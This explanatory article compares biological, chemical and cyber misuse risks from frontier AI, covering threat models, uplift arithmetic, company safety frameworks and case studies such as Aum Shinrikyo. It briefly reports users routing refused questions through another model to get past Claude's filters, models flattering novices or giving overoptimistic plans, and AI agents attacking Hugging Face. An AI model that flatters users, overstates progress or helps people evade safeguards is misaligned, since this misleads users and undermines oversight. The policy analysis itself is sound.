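# Biological, chemical and cyber misuse of frontier AI: how the three risks compare

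## What are the three domains, and why are they singled out?

AI developers and governments fear that people could use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to cause a catastrophe. They worry most often about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. One model can write software, explain a laboratory method and plan a long project, so a single release may affect all three risks.

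Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with a model's help. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced its first safety policy in September 2023, it distinguished misuse, such as terrorists or states using a model to create bioweapons, from destruction caused by models acting against their designers' intent. The distinction is less clear for cyberattacks, because a model that can break into a stranger's network can also attack the systems its developer uses to contain it. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the main safety policy of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, requires safeguards against both the user and the model itself for the company's more capable hacking models.

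Developers decide what to guard against by building threat models, which describe who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two ways to build a threat model and recommends using both. Analysts can start from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might bring it about, or start from something a model can do and ask how someone might abuse it.

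The risk in either case depends on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what an attacker could do with other available tools. A model that repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift. The measured uplift also depends on which tools the model is compared with, and OpenAI uses those that people had in 2021. If each new model were compared only with the one before it, every increase could look small while the total danger grew. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep".

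Uplift is hard to remove because much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the abilities that may speed up the discovery of medical treatments may also lower the barriers to creating biological threats. For example, on 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations may use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights (the numbers set during training) as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model. OpenAI changed who may use it and which questions it refuses. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 29.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

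### Expected harm

To compare such different dangers one needs a common measure. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common limits for all AI companies and use expected harm as the measure. For each type of attack they write

expected harm = N × P × H

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm that a success does.

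Suppose that criminals try a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, that one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and that each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. An attack that someone tries once in twenty years (N = 0.05), with a 2 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, would have the same expected harm, although on average a thousand years would pass between successes.

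AI can change any of the three numbers. If a model lets the fraudsters make five times as many attempts, the yearly harm they cause rises to $50 million, of which AI accounts for $40 million. If a model raises the rare attack's chance of success from 2 to 10 per cent, it also adds $40 million a year. Much of the disagreement about biological risk arises because crime statistics would soon show the first change but probably never the second.

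Many attacks are chains of steps that must all succeed, so P is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps worked. With three steps at 50, 10 and 10 per cent, P is 0.5 per cent. A model that makes the first step certain doubles P to 1 per cent, and can then raise it further only by helping with the other steps. Anterola and colleagues argue that a biological attack roughly fits this pattern. In their account, information is the main barrier in planning, where a language model helps most, while later steps depend on materials and practical skill, which AI affects less. They add that when an attacker can choose among several routes through a step, the chance of completing it is higher than the chance for any one route.

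The formula is more useful for organising the argument than for producing numbers. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues filled in every term, largely with their own estimates. For biology, they assigned no values to N or H and judged the evidence too thin to support a numerical limit.

### Five criteria for a tracked risk

Most ways of misusing AI don't appear on lists of catastrophic risks. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a risk most closely if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Three categories met these criteria: biological and chemical capabilities (treated as one category), cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up its own development, which is not a form of misuse. The framework doesn't score each domain against the criteria, but its definitions and threat descriptions provide most of the information needed to do so.

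*Plausible* means that there is an identifiable causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm, and all three domains meet this criterion fairly easily. OpenAI describes the same pathway for biological and chemical weapons. A model gives expert knowledge and help with laboratory work to people who have only basic training, which makes attacks by non-state groups more likely and more frequent. In cybersecurity, the pathway is automation. Skilled labour limits how many serious attacks a group can mount, and a model that does the work lifts that limit.

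The three domains differ in how measurable their risks are, which depends on having tests that closely track the potential for harm. Cyber risk is the most measurable, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network and record how far it gets. Anterola and colleagues report that on one simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in six attempts out of ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two out of ten; no model from before 2026 had finished it. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. Existing biological tests mostly cover planning and written laboratory advice, and there is no agreed test for the steps with the gravest consequences. Chemical risk is the least well measured. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and uses the results as indicators for its joint biological and chemical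 category, so a model's chemical danger is measured mainly by proxy.

OpenAI calls a harm *severe* if it means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biological misuse meets this threshold most easily, since in OpenAI's worst case a new agent that spreads readily and kills a large share of its victims could cause millions of deaths. OpenAI rates the potential severity of chemical threats lower, and gives this as its reason for testing biology first. A cyberattack on military or industrial systems might meet the threshold, but most cybercrime does far less damage. Anterola and colleagues estimate that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year worldwide, about $50 billion of it from phishing, email fraud and common malware. This split is weak evidence, since they concede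 that the dominance of small attacks is a modelling choice and not a finding, but it suggests that a definition based on single disasters can miss the combined harm of many small attacks.

OpenAI counts an outcome as *net new* if existing tools could not produce it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Biological and chemical weapons qualify because of the threat actor, since a novice could do with AI what once took an expert team or a state. Cyberattacks qualify mostly on scale and cost. If the outcome itself had to be new, all three domains would be excluded, because states have built biological and chemical weapons without AI and hackers were attacking computers long before 2021.

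A harm meets the last criterion if it is either *instantaneous* or *irremediable*. A chemical attack is instantaneous because its victims feel the harm at once. An epidemic takes weeks to build, but it may be irremediable, because nobody can recall an infection that is already spreading and a vaccine may not exist. Cyberattacks fit this criterion worst, since defenders can often repair the flaw and restore the data, and much of the loss is financial. Attacks that shut down a hospital or a power grid are exceptions, because people may die before anyone restores the service.

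In the same revision, OpenAI dropped persuasion, which it had tracked since 2023, because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. The criteria may change. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, after its own AI agents attacked the Hugging Face model-sharing site in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### Why nuclear and radiological weapons receive less attention

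Most lists also name nuclear and radiological weapons, usually under the abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but developers test for them much less. OpenAI explains why in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. Building a working nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, both very hard to get, and extensive expert knowledge that governments keep classified.

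Scarce materials and equipment keep an attacker's chance of success low, however good the model's advice is. Secrecy also makes the model harder to test. OpenAI holds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The risk therefore fails on measurability, and in April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked categories to a list of areas for further research. It still builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk requests about these weapons.

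The argument applies better to nuclear weapons than to radiological ones, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, because the barriers OpenAI lists are to making a nuclear bomb. For radiological weapons, OpenAI instead says that it expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe and will therefore research those first.

### How the grouping came about

Anthropic (2023) published the first company framework in September 2023. It focused on large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. According to *Responsible Scaling*, an analysis from the policy institute IAPS, Anthropic also planned separate tests for CBRN threats, cyber threats and models that copy themselves. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its own framework, which had four categories: cybersecurity,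 CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had grouped some risks partly for convenience, but it also gave reasons for keeping the categories separate: abilities in different fields may improve at different rates, each field needs its own experts to design the tests, and a safeguard aimed at one field disrupts less legitimate work than a general restriction. Within CBRN, it already treated biological and chemical weapons as more urgent because their material requirements "are not as onerous".

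At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds for "severe risks", but the text let them decide which risks those were. A day later, 27 countries and the European Union named help with chemical or biological weapons and AI's ability to evade human oversight as severe risks, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. That account does not list cyberattacks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

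The lists have kept changing since then. In 2025, OpenAI combined biological and chemical risks into one category and set radiological and nuclear risks aside, but its 2026 governance framework treats CBRN as one category again, so the company now uses both groupings. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber category, as Anterola and colleagues point out, although the company still tests for cyber abilities. The lists that include cyber keep it separate from the weapons. OpenAI's latest ratings support its 2023 argument for that separation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, places GPT-6 Astra at the highest level of concern for cybersecurity. GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights, has the same cybersecurity rating, but OpenAI rates its biological and chemical risk one level lower.

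The three domains also differ in which term of the formula AI seems most likely to change. Biological attacks are rare, and AI could make them more likely to succeed by helping people who would otherwise have failed, and more harmful by helping experts design something new. A chemical agent does not multiply, so the quantity an attacker can make and release limits the harm. In cyber, attempts are already numerous and attackers can use a model to make more with little effort, so the total harm can grow even if no single success is a disaster. Any part of this contrast could be wrong. The difficulty of the physical steps may keep biological attacks nearly as rare as before, and one intrusion into a power grid could do more harm than a year of fraud.

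## How could AI change the threat of a biological attack?

Anterola and colleagues identify the main barriers at each stage of a biological attack. An attacker needs information to plan the attack, and has to overcome physical obstacles and suppliers' checks to get materials. Laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey. Delivering the agent to victims poses physical and organisational problems, and the attacker has to avoid detection throughout.

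Suppose that 10,000 people try, and that those who fail at one stage never reach the next (all the numbers in this example are invented). Half of them work out a sound plan, which leaves 5,000. One in ten of those gets the materials, which leaves 500. One in twenty of the 500 manages the laboratory work, and one in five of the remaining 25 delivers the weapon. Five attempts in 10,000 succeed, or one in 2,000, which is the product of the four chances:

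0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0005

Each fraction covers only the people who got through the earlier stages. These people are probably more capable than the average beginner, and their skill also helps them at later stages, so using the average beginner's chance at every stage would give too low a result. For the same reason, Anterola and colleagues set the chances separately for each type of attacker.

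The table shows how the total changes as AI helps with more of the chain.

| Barrier | No AI | Planning advice | Planning advice and laboratory coaching | Help at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Materials | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Laboratory skill | 5% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Delivery | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Whole attack | 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 1,050 | about 1 in 210 | about 1 in 53 |

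Planning advice alone nearly doubles the attacker's chance of success, but even perfect advice would raise it only to one in 1,000. If the model also coaches the user through the laboratory work, the chance rises another fivefold. Modest help at several stages can have a large effect because the gains multiply, so doubling the chance of success at two stages quadruples the overall chance.

This result depends heavily on the 50 per cent in the first row, the share of people who could have worked out a plan unaided. If that share had been one in twenty, the same advice would have raised the total nineteenfold. People who say that chatbots only repeat what a search engine would find are in effect claiming that the share was already high. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, disagrees in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the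 online AI publication Transformer. He sees a stark difference between getting all the information from one typed question and trying, probably without success, to assemble it yourself.

A stage is also less of an obstacle than it looks if there are several ways through it. Suppose there are three ways to get the materials, each with a 10 per cent chance, and the attacker can try them all. He fails only if all three fail:

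chance of success = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 27.1 per cent

Without any AI, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would then be about one in 740 instead of one in 2,000. Anterola and colleagues think that both materials and delivery work this way, so a model that allows only one route for each understates the risk. Alternative routes also weaken defences, because closing one of the three lowers the attacker's chance at that step only from 27 to 19 per cent. But the formula assumes that the routes fail independently. If a lack of money or credentials blocks all three at once, the chance stays close to 10 per cent. Anterola and colleagues leave open how many usable routes there are, and suspect that the number depends on the attacker.

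### Can AI supply practical skill?

Much of the dispute about biological risk concerns whether AI can raise the laboratory number. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses the sociologist Harry Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so. Somatic knowledge is skill of the hands and senses, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. Communal knowledge belongs to a group of people who have worked together. The paper also cites a 2014 study by Ouagrham-Gormley that found tacit knowledge to be a binding constraint on weapons programmes.

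Sceptics conclude that advice from a chatbot won't help a beginner much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points to a large gap between using AI to describe a dangerous design and carrying it out, especially for people without relevant expertise. The trials so far mostly support the sceptics. In one reported by Transformer, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, and those with AI did not do significantly better than those with only the internet, though the models dated from mid-2025. A newer and much smaller trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that AI did not materially help novices, but it tested only planning.

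The opposing argument is that much of what people call tacit knowledge isn't tacit. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The result surprised Götting, whose organisation had designed the test to probe hands-on knowledge. He suggests that people call such knowledge tacit because, unlike a language model, they can't hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them. Anterola and colleagues also cite Brent and McKelvey (2025), who report that existing models can guide users through laboratory work that sceptics consider a serious obstacle.

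Götting's explanation works well for weak tacit knowledge but less well for the somatic kind, because knowing why an experiment failed doesn't give someone the manual skill to do it. This may be why models do so well on troubleshooting tests while the novices who use them do not. A novice may also not notice what went wrong, or may describe it badly to the model. Better tools could narrow the gap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, models can already give tailored advice over live video and audio. Robotic laboratories that take instructions remotely could remove some of the manual work, although Transformer notes that many tasks are still too complex to automate fully.

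Anterola and colleagues conclude that the practical barriers still hold but are weakening. None of the work they cite shows AI guiding anyone through a complete attack. They therefore treat the barriers' protection as temporary and recommend watching for any steady rise in the chances of success at the practical stages.

### Novices, expert teams and states

The size of each barrier depends on who the attacker is, so analysts use several threat models. In one, a novice with basic scientific training reproduces a known biological threat. The Frontier Model Forum found in 2025 that this was the only biological threat model on which its member companies fully agreed. Anthropic covers known weapons in a separate chapter of its risk reporting. AI would mainly raise such a novice's chance of success, but it might also lead to more attempts if more people thought an attack was possible.

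In another threat model, a team of experts produces a biological threat worse than any known one. Anterola and colleagues describe such a team as having doctoral training and access to a laboratory. Its members need little help with basic information or technique, so a model helps them most by improving the design, speeding up the work or supplying knowledge from a neighbouring field. The main effect would be to make a successful attack more harmful. A model could help such a team a great deal without offering anything a novice could use.

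A state biological weapons programme already has money, staff, laboratories and legal cover for buying materials. AI would save it time and might make up for a shortage of specialists. AI companies can do less about states than about any other attacker, because a state can run its own models. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, says that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, state programmes that develop new weapons fall beyond the range that company safety thresholds cover.

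Experts disagree about which of these attackers AI helps most. In company tests that Transformer describes, models made experts faster but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and giving poor strategic advice. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about untrained people. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, tests with only beginners could miss the people AI helps most.

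### Chatbots and biological design tools

The threat depends on the kind of AI as well as the kind of attacker. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions in ordinary language, while biological design tools are trained on biological data to predict or design biological structures. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. Before 2020, working out a single shape could take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. AlphaFold has now predicted more than 200 million.

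Like the researcher Jonas Sandbrink, Anterola and colleagues separate the risks of chatbots from those of biological design tools. Chatbots mostly make information easier to get, while design tools affect the biological agent itself. In terms of expected harm, a chatbot mainly raises the chance that an attack succeeds, and does so for many people. A design tool could make a successful attack more harmful, but only for the few people who know how to use it.

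Those few need real expertise. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up one protein in AlphaFold's database and was soon confused by the results. Even an expert has to test the designs, because many fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which a model generated a heavily modified virus from scratch. That virus infects bacteria, not people, so the result shows that AI can design a whole viral genome but gives little evidence of how hard it would be to design a human pathogen.

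Companies can block a chatbot user, but they often can't do the same with design tools, because a developer can't take back an open tool once someone has downloaded it. One study in the same report rated 23 per cent of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards.

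The two kinds of AI are also becoming harder to separate. Developers are adding chat interfaces to design tools, and AI agents (models that carry out tasks using other software) can now run these tools for users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that the software connecting a model to outside tools can also give users help that the model alone would have withheld. A well-designed agent might therefore let a less skilled person attempt what only an expert team could do before. Researchers have hardly measured how much easier these interfaces make the tools to use, and the person would still have to do the laboratory work.

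### Why the possible harm is so large

The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and Transformer describes them as the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so the harm depended on how much material the attacker had and whom it reached.

A contagious agent doesn't have this limit, because the attacker has to cause only the first few cases and the victims then unknowingly infect others. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection and more than a million in the twentieth. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but the final toll can still be far out of proportion to the attacker's resources.

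Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, after Europeans had brought it to the Americas. That is at least a million times as many people as the anthrax letters killed. The epidemic was not a planned attack, and its victims had neither immunity nor modern medicine, so a modern smallpox outbreak might kill far fewer. But when an attack could kill very many people, even a small chance of success can mean a large number of expected deaths. If a successful attack killed a million people, the one-in-2,000 chance in the example would mean 500 expected deaths per attempt, or about 4,750 with laboratory coaching.

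An attacker can't control whom a contagious disease infects, and it may kill people on his own side. This should deter most states and most groups with political aims, but not someone who wants to kill indiscriminately. It is also uncertain how much worse an engineered disease could be than a natural one. Engineers can make many changes to a pathogen at once, whereas evolution changes it gradually. The experts who spoke to Transformer doubted that even the best virologists could yet design a highly lethal and highly contagious pathogen to order with the AI then available, but they could not say how far off that was.

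### The cases Anthropic reported

Until September 2026, there was little public evidence of how people with biological training were using AI for sensitive work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

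The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research would have altered a virus in ways that could help vaccine developers or make the virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Its developers had built the platform to use a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

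In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on an animal virus with pandemic potential. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to two of its weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mainly clerical. A third user, who had bought access through a reseller, used the much more capable Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

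The other two cases involved state-supported research on toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. Anthropic's filters mostly allowed it because the company had designed them to stop novices from getting help with known weapons of mass harm, whereas these were trained scientists working on new compounds. One of the scientists asked Claude to keep the descriptions of the substances vague in official progress reports.

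Anthropic banned the users but doesn't claim that they meant any harm. Such research is dual use, so a competent attacker would say that it was for a vaccine. The scientists may not even know its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that they were doing basic or defensive work. The company had to rely on circumstantial signs, such as a military institute, a hidden identity or a deliberately vague report. Some of these signs are weak, since a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide his location to get access, even if his work is harmless.

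Outside readers drew firmer conclusions than Anthropic did. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Weber, who reviewed the report before publication, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the military institute's research into a weapon. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls to do dual-use work, and "not of the imminence of biological threats". In 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

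All five cases involve working scientists rather than the novice in the companies' shared threat model, and several had state support. This fits the view that people with training have the most to gain from AI, but Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such use is. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's judgement, because it withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

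### Why are biological attacks so rare?

Sceptics also doubt that a lack of knowledge is what prevents attacks. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, and hardly any of the recipients have ever carried out an attack. If expertise were the main barrier, attacks should have become more common as the number of experts grew. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use a biological weapon.

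Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the danger comes from people who have the motive but lack the skill. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a massive scale if it were easy. The roughly 250,000 biologists who earn doctorates in the United States over 25 years would probably include no such person, but a country of 300 million would include 300. The good record of trained biologists is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if AI gave everyone else the same abilities.

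The reply holds only if AI can give an ordinary person the skills a biologist gains through years of training, and the laboratory trials have not yet shown that it can. It also assumes that would-be killers would choose a slow and difficult biological project over a gun. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that scientists have not agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to tell whether a lack of knowledge or a lack of motive has kept the number low.

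## How does the chemical threat differ from the biological one?

A chemical agent does not reproduce, so its victims don't pass it on as they would a contagious disease. The harm depends on how much the attacker makes and how much of that reaches people. To do ten times the harm, the attacker needs roughly ten times the quantity or a much better way of delivering it.

Some biological agents, such as anthrax, share this limit. But an attacker can still grow a living agent from a small amount, whereas a chemist needs ingredients in proportion to the output.

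Making more of a chemical agent also means more purchases, more space and more chances of an accident, and any of these may attract attention. Suppose that each batch carries a 10 per cent risk that someone notices and stops the project (an invented figure). The attacker then has a 35 per cent chance of finishing ten batches and a 4 per cent chance of finishing thirty:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

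Thirty batches could do three times the harm of ten, but the attacker is only about an eighth as likely to complete thirty as ten. In the expected-harm formula, H rises but P falls faster. The calculation assumes that somebody is watching, which is often untrue, and it doesn't apply to a state that makes weapons in its own protected factories.

A chatbot can't supply the material, but it might make the attacker harder to notice. In a TIME essay, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) warn that advanced AI can help people get round export controls and hide their tracks. If AI halved the risk of detection per batch from 10 to 5 per cent, the chance of finishing thirty batches would rise from 4 to 21 per cent.

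### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried both biological and chemical weapons, so it is the natural case for comparing them. At its peak it had more than 10,000 followers in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025). Its founder, Shoko Asahara, recruited scientists from Japan's best universities. The cult also had access to hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, according to the terrorism researcher Peter Bergen in CTC Sentinel (2026).

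Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed, although Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls it the most extensive non-state programme ever uncovered. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, used insiders' accounts to study what went wrong. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), an article on the study's first edition, reports that the cult's chief biologist had trained in the wrong branch of microbiology, contamination spoiled the production, and the equipment for releasing the agents worked badly. It also reports that one member fell into a vat of what should have been a deadly toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning.

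The cult's chemists did better than its biologists. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while in chemistry "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". The cult could also buy what it needed on the open market. It made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 five members released it on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush hour.

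Sources give the death toll of the Tokyo subway sarin attack as 13 or 14. The lower figure leaves out a victim who died in 2020 after years of severe after-effects. Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026) gives 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, from Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. Its injury count is lower because it includes only people who received benefit payments.

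Bergen concludes that even a group with scientific knowledge and a lot of money could not build a true weapon of mass destruction. The case also supports the argument about observation. Danzig's team called the police's pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax", but even occasional police action made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times. A lawyer for the survivors told ABC News that the police could have prevented the subway attack if they had linked the cult to its earlier crimes.

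Aum's history is less useful as evidence about AI. If chemical knowledge is closer to a recipe, a chatbot should be able to convey more of it than of the practical skill that biology demands. But trained chemists need that help least, and Aum had them, so we can learn little from its history about what a novice could do with a model. In biology, a model might have made up for the missing specialist but not for dirty equipment. It is also unclear whether a model would have corrected the cult's self-deception. Aum's leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, and when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the model also gave overoptimistic plans until the testers challenged it.

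Later groups did no better with chemical weapons. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chemical bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the CIA officer who led operations against the bombers told Bergen that the blast killed the victims, not the chemical. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, but produced only crude or weak chemical weapons. Both groups had easier ways to kill, so they may not have tried as hard as Aum did.

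### The 2022 toxicity experiment

In chemistry, as in biology, specialised design tools raise a different worry from chatbots. The best-known demonstration comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used an AI model to generate new, safe drugs. A Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats asked the company to examine how someone could misuse such a model. For the experiment, a scientist rewarded the model for finding toxic compounds instead of safe ones.

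*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reported 40,000 candidate compounds in six hours, a figure repeated in *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (Suuberg, 2022). *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that became a computational proof, and as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs.

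The experiment showed that a tool built to avoid harm could just as easily be used to search for harmful compounds. Its output was a list of compounds that the model predicted to be toxic, not a weapon, and such predictions can be wrong. Audrey Kurth Cronin, whom Bergen quotes, pointed out in 2022 that nobody had shown that the compounds could be made, or that they would be stable and effective. She added that drug companies use the same method and find few compounds worth producing among millions. Even with a workable compound, an attacker would still have to make it in quantity and deliver it.

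New compounds also don't solve the problem most attackers have. Aum used an existing nerve agent and struggled to produce and deliver it. A list of 40,000 candidates is most useful to an expert team or a state with the laboratories to test them. A more toxic compound would do more harm per unit, but the total harm would still depend on the quantity.

### Why developers test chemistry less

Developers put biology first mainly because the harm a chemical weapon can do is limited by its quantity. The worst case in OpenAI's framework depends on an agent that spreads easily and on society having few defences against it. The company uses its biological tests in place of chemical ones, but it promises safeguards against both kinds of weapon. When a model crosses the biological threshold, the chemical safeguards therefore apply too, even if nobody has tested its knowledge of chemistry.

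Anthropic also treats chemical and biological threats as one category but has tested them very unequally, and it hardly reported on chemistry in 2025. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes threat models focused on biological risks, and its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, has a section for biological results but none for chemical ones.

Anthropic paid chemistry more attention in its 2026 documents, though not consistently. In April, it had two specialists in defence against chemical weapons probe Claude Mythos Preview for dangerous help, compared with more than a dozen experts in biology. It asked the chemical experts to consider attacks with more than 3,000 casualties and the biological experts to consider events well beyond COVID-19, so it built a large difference in scale into the test. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported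 no dedicated chemical weapons testing. The company had also skipped the expert sessions in biology, because it judged an earlier model to be stronger, but it still ran automated biological tests, for which it had no chemical equivalent.

Three chemistry experts took part in the evaluation of Mythos 5.1 in September, and all the automated tests were again biological. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* (2026), an outside assessment, accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model can't replace the world-leading specialists needed for a novel weapon, but objects that so few experts provide only weak evidence for it. It also objects that Anthropic reported no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although the company had given outsiders a version of the model to examine for other risks.

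Chemical risks have received less testing than biological ones, but throughout 2026 Anthropic monitored its models for chemical misuse and ran filters that block the most dangerous chemical weapons content when that content has no legitimate use.

### Does the focus on pandemics leave likelier attacks neglected?

Hersman and Nelson think this order of priorities has gone too far. They argue that companies and their advisers concentrate on a lone terrorist with a virus, and neglect states, organised groups and attacks with chemicals or explosives. They think such attacks are more probable than an engineered pandemic and could still kill many people. They also argue that a test for pandemic risk cannot replace tests for the other risks, because making and using a chemical weapon involves entirely different technical steps.

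Their last argument is that someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack with AI today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow", and a system that reacts only to the worst threats would miss this warning sign. Aum gives the argument some support, because the same people pursued both kinds of weapon and kept returning to biology after repeated failures. An investigation into either programme could therefore have exposed the other.

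Defenders of the current priorities can point to expected harm. Attacks that each killed 14 people, as in Tokyo, would have to happen about 70,000 times as often as attacks that each killed a million to cause the same number of deaths. Amodei's warning, quoted in Transformer, is about giving malicious people "an easy way to kill millions of people", which a weapon whose harm is limited by its quantity rarely offers. But an attack that kills a million people is still hypothetical, unlike the one in Tokyo, and Transformer notes that such warnings rest on limited evidence.

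A second answer is that AI may add little to the simplest attacks, which would then fail OpenAI's "net new" criterion. Bergen notes that the gunman who killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016 had no training from any terrorist group, yet killed about ten times as many people as the anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to a leading weapons researcher. Terrorists do use AI for conventional attacks. CTC Sentinel reports that Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Their use of AI does not by itself show that it made the attacks deadlier.

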